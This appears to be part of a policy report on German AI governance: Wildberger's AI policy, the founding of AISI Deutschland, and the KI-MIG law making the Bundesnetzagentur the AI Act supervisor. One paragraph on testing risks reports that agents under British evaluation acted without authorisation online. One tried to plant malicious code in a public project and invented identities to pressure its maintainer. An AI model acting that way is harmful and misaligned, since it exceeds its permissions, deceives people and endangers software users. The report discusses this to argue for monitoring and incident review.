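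Much of this criticism is fair. Wildberger's two teams leave no obvious place for someone who wants AI and also wants to know whether it works, and his own warnings in September would not have fit in Team Yes. Menhard is less convincing on his motives. She cites research by the campaign group LobbyControl on personal connections between Wildberger and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and suggests that the summit's gaps are hard to explain without them. A simpler explanation is that Wildberger had been making the same economic case since he took office.

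The summit's official theme was secure, sovereign and competitive AI, but the government did not define "sovereign". Horstmann wanted open-source models, which users can run and change themselves. The government has instead formed a technology alliance with Canada, and the Canadian company Cohere, whose models are closed, has bought Germany's Aleph Alpha. The purchase reduces dependence on the United States but leaves Germany without its best-known independent developer of large models.

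On 30 November Wildberger said that Europe could still catch up with the United States and China (LKZ's *Wildberger hält europäische KI-Aufholjagd für möglich* (2026)). In an interview with the news agency dpa, published the next day in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI*, he called growth of more than 4% or 5% "totally realistic" if Germany used AI on a quite different scale, and admitted that the country was too slow. The German economy last grew by more than 4% in 2010, when it was recovering from the financial crisis.

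Wildberger described young people's entry into work as the greatest social challenge and a task for a generation. Some industries were hiring fewer of them because machines already did certain tasks better. He had no finished answer, but spoke of a new "contract" to make sure that young people still got into work. He thought it too early to discuss an unconditional basic income. Companies first had to use AI to create growth, which the country could then use to help people through the change. This order makes sense because the money does not exist yet, but it helps less if jobs disappear before the growth arrives, and the young people he was worried about were already feeling the effects.

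In the same interview, Wildberger rejected a break with the United States. To him, digital sovereignty means having secure systems in which Germans control their own data, and developing key European technologies. He also warned that autonomous systems were making cyberattacks faster and more far-reaching, and mentioned the manipulation of networked refrigeration systems in supermarkets. He put much of the responsibility for protecting against attacks on citizens and companies, who he said had to close known security gaps in their own equipment.

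Wildberger's position on ordinary uses of AI has changed little since 2025. He still wants lighter rules and faster adoption. In 2026 he also demanded international control of the most capable systems. The two positions are compatible because rules for a recruitment tool address different dangers from rules for a model that can break into computers. But international control depends on other governments, whereas Germany can push for deregulation in Brussels straight away.

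### AISI Deutschland

Germany's most concrete step on advanced AI is a new institute. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Germany had endorsed a plan to build up and connect state AI safety institutes, but it did not found one. In March 2025, *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (Fox and Leicht 2025) complained that more and more countries had such institutes while Germany and Italy remained outside the international network.

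Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual abilities in cyberattack and defence, made the gap more obvious. According to CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, the UK AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the model's release. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) concluded that the German government did not know in enough detail what such models could do.

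On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council, a cabinet committee chaired by the chancellor, decided to set up the national AI safety institute. It was to analyse the capabilities and risks of modern models, work with similar bodies abroad and develop common standards, with a focus on cybersecurity in Germany (The Decoder). Wildberger wanted it to follow the British example, test new models quickly and advise the government (dpa, *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*).

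The digital and interior ministries jointly set up Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute (invest-in.berlin, *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute*, 2026). For now it is a "virtual" institute with no legal form of its own, and it draws on staff and expertise from two existing authorities. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the cybersecurity authority under the interior ministry, covers security, and the Bundesnetzagentur covers safety (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). Roughly, security concerns attackers and misuse, and safety concerns harm from the models' own behaviour.

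This core was already working in early August, when the Digital Ministry reported contacts with the British and French institutes and the European Commission's AI Office. The government announced the official start on 31 August, under the name AISI Deutschland and without a photo call (dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026)). It chose Berlin for the first phase to keep the institute close to the ministries it advises. Munich and Saarbrücken had campaigned to host the institute, and Saarland had offered to cover the rent for a time. Saarland's economics minister plans to try again for the second phase.

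### What the institute may do, and with whom

The government has not fixed the institute's long-term mandate. The National Security Council focused mainly on cybersecurity, but the Digital Ministry has announced a wider range of subjects for the second phase. It wants the institute to study the opportunities of AI as well as its risks. Proposals for the work on risk include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and the loss of human control over AI, which the British institute also studies. Pralle and colleagues point out that the German institute might also need to examine specialised models, such as those that work with genetic sequences and could help someone design a pathogen.

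Bitkom wants the AI security institute to concentrate on advanced models and national security. Researchers at DFKI, Germany's main AI research centre, would add privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, health care and policing, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). Kevin Baum, one of the researchers behind an earlier plan for such an institute, also warned against simply building another centre and adding to the fragmentation. Bitkom's narrower focus looks better for the first years, because other authorities already deal with employment and data protection, while hardly any German authority has experience of testing the most advanced models.

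Such tests require access to models, preferably before release, and nothing obliges developers to give it to a German research institute. The present arrangement may discourage developers from giving access, because the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur both have enforcement powers. A developer might fear that the Bundesnetzagentur would use confidential information to ask the European Commission to act against it. The BSI has answered that the institute will not regulate or supervise the market. Pralle and colleagues would go further and let the institute share only general findings with the two authorities, not confidential information about particular developers.

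Wählisch sees the opposite danger. The British institute can find a dangerous capability but cannot make a company delay a release or improve its safeguards, and the company can mention the government's test in its own reports without saying what the testers found. He therefore wants a formal way to pass findings to an authority that can act on them. This is hard to combine with strict confidentiality. The government could publish in advance which kinds of danger the institute must report and to whom, so that developers would know what they were agreeing to, though some might still refuse.

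Testing also carries risks. In July 2026 agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the open internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the agent internet access without actively monitoring it, but discovered and disclosed the incident itself. Wählisch argues that the German institute needs continuous monitoring, strict limits on access and independent review of serious incidents.

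### Pay, money and legal form

Wildberger's promise of world-class experts is hard to keep on ordinary public-sector pay. German budget rules bar most bodies that depend on federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. The British institute has £66 million a year and pays better than the rest of the civil service. German proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, but the government has not adopted any.

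Pralle and colleagues favour a limited company (GmbH) owned entirely by the federal government. Their model is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which is also a GmbH. A 2023 law allows SPRIND to decide for itself to pay above the usual limit where it has compelling reasons, and to carry 30% of its annual federal funding over into later years. This flexibility would suit an institute whose priorities can change within weeks.

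Most of these freedoms, however, come from the special law, not the legal form. A GmbH without such a law would still face the pay rule. The legal form would not guarantee independence either, because the government, as sole owner, would appoint the director and could issue instructions. Wählisch wants stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. He points to the United States, where the Trump administration renamed the national AI safety institute in 2025 and gave it a mission closer to industrial policy. AISI Deutschland would need these protections under any legal form, particularly because the Digital Ministry is also responsible for promoting AI.

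In July the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal structure. In October it said that it had no concrete plans for the institute's organisation, staff or funding and would expand it step by step, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

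## How the Bundesnetzagentur became the AI Act supervisor, 2024 to 2026

Article 70 of the AI Act required every member state to name its supervisors by 2 August 2025. Each state needed at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market, investigates complaints and can impose fines. It also needed a notifying authority, which authorises the testing bodies that certify some high-risk systems. Germany missed the deadline by almost a year. The Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, were already law during that time, but no German authority had the power to enforce them.

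### From the first draft to the law

Under Scholz, the ministries drafted a law that gave the Bundesnetzagentur the main role, but the draft lapsed with the old parliament after the coalition collapsed. Wildberger's Digital Ministry presented a new draft, the KI-MIG, in September 2025, and the cabinet approved the bill on 11 February 2026. The Bundestag first debated it on 20 March, when Wildberger gave his speech about the founder from Munich. Three days later, its digital committee heard ten experts, including the federal data protection commissioner and the heads of the Bundesnetzagentur and the BSI.

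The committee changed the bill on 10 June, and the Bundestag passed it late the next evening. The CDU/CSU and SPD voted for it and the AfD, Greens and Left voted against it, according to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*. The Left had abstained in committee.

The law did not need the consent of the state governments in the Bundesrat, so on 10 July the chamber could only decide whether to call the mediation committee, in which the two chambers renegotiate a bill. Hamburg abstained (Hamburger Senat's *Abstimmverhalten des Landes Hamburg in der 1067. Sitzung des Bundesrates*, 2026), which had the effect of a no vote because the motion needed a majority of all the votes in the chamber. The Bundesrat let the law through, and the association of Germany's technical inspection companies promptly called for supervision to be built up quickly (TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*). The KI-MIG took effect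 on 29 July, the day after it was published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026).

### The claim of the data protection authorities

The data protection authorities were the Bundesnetzagentur's main rivals for the role. According to heise online, they wanted to supervise at least the most sensitive high-risk systems themselves.

The government preferred the Bundesnetzagentur because it wanted supervision that was friendly to innovation and involved little bureaucracy. The CDU/CSU argued in committee that the choice pooled expertise and used existing structures. There is also a legal argument that the AI Act is built like a product safety law, and the Bundesnetzagentur already checks products such as radio equipment. Data protection authorities specialise in personal data, which some AI systems, such as those in a power grid,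 hardly use. Most private companies also answer to the data protection authority of their own state, so making these authorities the supervisors would have divided the supervision of business among the states.

These reasons are weaker for the police, border control and the courts, where nearly all the data is personal and the data protection authorities already have experience. For these fields, the AI Act requires the supervisor to be either a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence under an EU directive on data protection in law enforcement.

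Germany instead chose an independent AI market surveillance chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur. Its three members, the agency's president and two vice-presidents, decide by simple majority and may neither seek nor accept instructions. Agency staff answer only to these members while working for the chamber. The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year, with the first report due by 31 March 2027.

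The Bundesrat doubted that this complied with EU law and warned that the European Commission might take Germany to court. It asked the government to consider involving the data protection authorities. The government answered that it had already examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber met the directive's conditions. Both positions are in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026).

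The Left objected that the same people run the chamber and the agency, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). This is a serious problem because the president must be completely independent in one role while running a federal agency under ministerial supervision in the other. Under the directive, a supervisor should also have its own staff and a separate budget, but the chamber uses the agency's staff and resources. The government can point to the clear ban on instructions, but only a court could settle whether that is enough.

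The data protection authorities kept a smaller role. They assess data protection in the test environments for companies, and the AI supervisors have to involve them in matters that affect their work. The Greens wanted the authorities to issue data protection guidelines that would bind the AI supervisors, but the coalition rejected this.

### What the states objected to

The states mostly asked the federal government to reduce their workload. The bill gave them two large tasks. Their existing inspectors were to check AI in products they already supervised, such as machinery, and each state was to supervise the AI used by its own authorities and municipalities. The second task first appeared in the February 2026 bill.

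On 27 March the Bundesrat warned of fragmented supervision and of different verdicts on the same system. It wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in products as well. The government refused, arguing that nobody can judge the risk of AI in a machine or a medical device separately from the product. It also wanted companies to keep dealing with the authorities they knew. It had serious constitutional doubts about letting a federal agency supervise the states' public authorities.

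The states worried, for example, that up to sixteen supervisors might have to assess identical tax software, since one state usually develops a program for all of them. The Bundesrat proposed that the assessment by the developing state's supervisor should also count in every other state that used the program unchanged. It also wanted a clause allowing states to transfer supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur by treaty. The government promised to examine both ideas, but neither is in the final law. The Bundesnetzagentur nevertheless says that states may delegate supervision to it. The tax proposal in particular would have spared supervisors repeat assessments of identical software, which add little.

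The Bundesrat also disputed the government's cost estimate for states and municipalities, which was €33.1 million a year plus a one-off €28,000. It called the one-off figure unrealistic and said the states had not had enough time to make reliable estimates. The government replied that it had projected the costs from a survey of states responsible for 76.5% of all the states' market surveillance. This method is reasonable for estimating the cost of existing inspectors, but not of supervisors that did not exist yet. The government also refused to reimburse the states, because under the constitution each level of government pays for its own tasks.

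The Bundesrat had asked for twelve more months to set up the new state supervisors. The government rejected this too, because the Bundesnetzagentur would have had to supervise state authorities in the meantime.

### Who supervises what

Under the final law, the Bundesnetzagentur supervises every AI system that the law does not assign to another authority. The table shows four common examples.

| Example | Who uses or provides it | Supervisor |
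|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | Private company, including a bank | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Hiring tool | State or municipal authority | Authority named by that state |
| Credit scoring | Bank | BaFin, the federal financial regulator |
| Face recognition | Federal police | Independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur |
| Face recognition | State police | Authority named by that state |
| General-purpose AI model | Its developer | The European Commission's AI Office |

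A bank therefore has two AI supervisors. BaFin is responsible only for systems "directly" connected with a regulated financial activity. The Bundesrat wanted to drop "directly" because banks also use AI in risk management and other internal work, and it was unclear who would supervise that. The government replied that BaFin should not have to become an expert on recruitment, and that most cases would be obvious. This is convincing for a hiring tool, but risk management is harder to assign because BaFin already supervises how banks manage their risks. The government left such borderline cases to be settled in practice.

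Supervision of face recognition is divided between levels of government. Most German police officers work for the states, so the chamber will not supervise most police use of AI, even though it was designed with the police in mind. It also does not review individual operations. If officers want to search for a suspect with face recognition, the chamber can check the system, but not whether the conditions for using it in that case were met.

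The Bundesnetzagentur has no powers of its own over general-purpose AI models, although it contributes to the work of AISI Deutschland. It can become responsible for a product that a company builds on someone else's model. For example, if a German firm turns such a model into a hiring tool, the agency supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. If one company develops both the model and the system built on it, the AI Act gives the AI Office powers over the system too.

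The law makes further exceptions. Authorities under state law supervise AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising. The Bundesnetzagentur may act against federal tax and customs authorities' use of AI in tax matters only if the finance ministry agrees. If the two do not agree within a deadline set by the agency, the ministry takes over the case, even though it is responsible for the tax administration.

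### Powers and fines

The Bundesnetzagentur can demand documents, inspect companies without notice, obtain a product under a false identity and take it apart, order changes and have a dangerous system withdrawn. It may enter business premises only during normal hours, unless there is an urgent danger to public safety.

The KI-MIG adapts these powers to software. Inspectors can examine a system remotely, for example through a programming interface, and bring in outside technicians. The KI-MIG does not require the continuous remote access that the Data Ethics Commission suggested in 2019 for the most dangerous permitted systems.

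The AI Act itself sets the largest fines:

- Using a banned practice can cost up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.
- Breaking most other duties, including those for high-risk systems, can cost up to €15 million or 3%.
- Giving authorities false information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%.

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized firms. The KI-MIG adds fines of up to €50,000 for lesser offences, such as withholding documents from an authority or failing to explain a decision to the person affected. After an appeal against one of the AI Act's large fines, a public prosecutor who takes over the case can drop it only with the supervisor's consent.

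Public authorities do not pay fines. If a federal office breaks the rules, the supervisor normally first has to inform the body that oversees the office and let it comment. The supervisor can still order changes, but it has less leverage than against a company. The exemption is defensible because fining an authority would only move public money around, but it makes publicity more important as a means of pressure.

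A company that appeals against a BaFin order on AI must obey it while the appeal is pending. The KI-MIG has no equivalent general rule for the Bundesnetzagentur, so the agency may have to justify immediate enforcement case by case.

### Coordination without authority

A coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur gives other supervisors expert help with difficult decisions when they ask, and tries to get them to answer legal questions consistently. But it cannot give them instructions. The government attributed this to the constitutional ban on mixed administration, which largely prevents federal authorities from deciding for state ones.

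In June the Bundestag's digital committee slightly strengthened the centre, which can now offer training and recommend inspection methods on its own initiative. The digital committee also provided for a federal-state committee in which supervisors can discuss actual cases, though the results are not binding.

Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) welcomed the law for clarifying responsibilities. According to heise online, the association also warned that the states might judge identical systems differently and leave companies with a bureaucratic patchwork. Regular discussion between supervisors should prevent many such conflicts, especially when they are new and short of specialists, but it will not help when two of them interpret the law differently and neither gives way. A company could then be allowed to sell the same software to police forces in one state but not in another,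 at least until the courts decided.

Anyone can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, which passes the complaint to the right supervisor and tells the complainant who is handling it. The German whistleblower law also protects employees who report violations of the AI Act. The Greens wanted binding deadlines for handling complaints and regular publication of patterns in them, but the coalition adopted neither.

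### Test environments for companies

The Bundesnetzagentur also has to run at least one regulatory sandbox (*KI-Reallabor*), where it helps companies identify risks and work out what the law requires. Small firms, start-ups, universities and research institutes get priority. A company that follows the agency's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act for what it does in the sandbox, but it remains liable for any damage.

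The Bundesrat supported the plan but pointed out that the government was not providing the technical infrastructure to train and test systems. This could matter most to start-ups, which often need computing power as well as legal advice.

Companies can also test high-risk systems under real conditions outside a sandbox. They have to submit a plan to the responsible supervisor, and the test counts as approved if the supervisor doesn't respond within 30 days. This protects companies from slow officials, but an understaffed supervisor could approve a risky test without having looked at it.

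### The first months

Klaus Müller, president of the Bundesnetzagentur since 2022, previously headed Germany's federation of consumer organisations and served as a Green state minister. When the law took effect, he promised to protect security and fundamental rights and to promote innovation. He described his agency as "an enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem" (Bundesnetzagentur (2026)). It was already running an AI Service Desk, where companies and authorities can find guidance and use an online tool to estimate their system's risk level under the law.

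Advice is probably the most useful help the agency can offer at this stage, because many firms do not know which duties will apply to them. But a company may hesitate to describe its doubts to an authority that can later fine it, and the sandbox's protection covers only the few firms that get a place.

The agency has had little to enforce so far, because the EU has postponed the most demanding part of the AI Act. After the changes known as the Digital Omnibus, the timetable is as follows:

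| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

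The Bundesnetzagentur can already act against the hiring tool if it reads applicants' emotions in video interviews, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work. The agency cannot yet penalise the provider for breaking the high-risk rules on data quality or human oversight. The delay also gives the states some of the time they had asked for.

The agency's staffing for this work is less clear. In committee, the AfD spoke of 43 new posts at the Bundesnetzagentur and €49 million a year in additional costs, and called the new structure bloated. The annual cost matches the official estimates, under which the federal government would bear €15.9 million and the states the rest. The Greens thought supervision would be too weak and demanded enough posts and money from the day the law took effect. The CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted in a Bundestag committee to recommend rejecting the Greens' motion.

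Forty-three posts may be enough while the agency mainly gives advice and enforces a few bans. That seems a small number for checking hiring tools, education software and critical infrastructure across the country from December 2027, especially since the agency is also supposed to lend its expertise to the states. The agency did not mention staff numbers when it announced its new role, and little is publicly known about its casework so far.

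AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions, criticised the lack of a compulsory public register of AI used by authorities, heise online reported. The register that the Bundestag added in June covers only high-risk systems in critical infrastructure and is not public. Secrecy makes sense for software that controls a power station, but that does not justify hiding which programs an office uses to decide on benefits.

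Civil-society groups had also called for an independent advisory board on AI. The coalition decided instead that the digital committee would consult experts from research, business, public administration and civil society twice a year. The SPD presented this as a clear improvement, but members of parliament choose the experts, who have no right to information from the agency.

The coalition also responded to its critics by requiring an early review of the new structure. The government has to carry out a first review within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, and a fuller one by July 2029. The first review is due less than two months after the duties for high-risk systems in sensitive uses start to apply.
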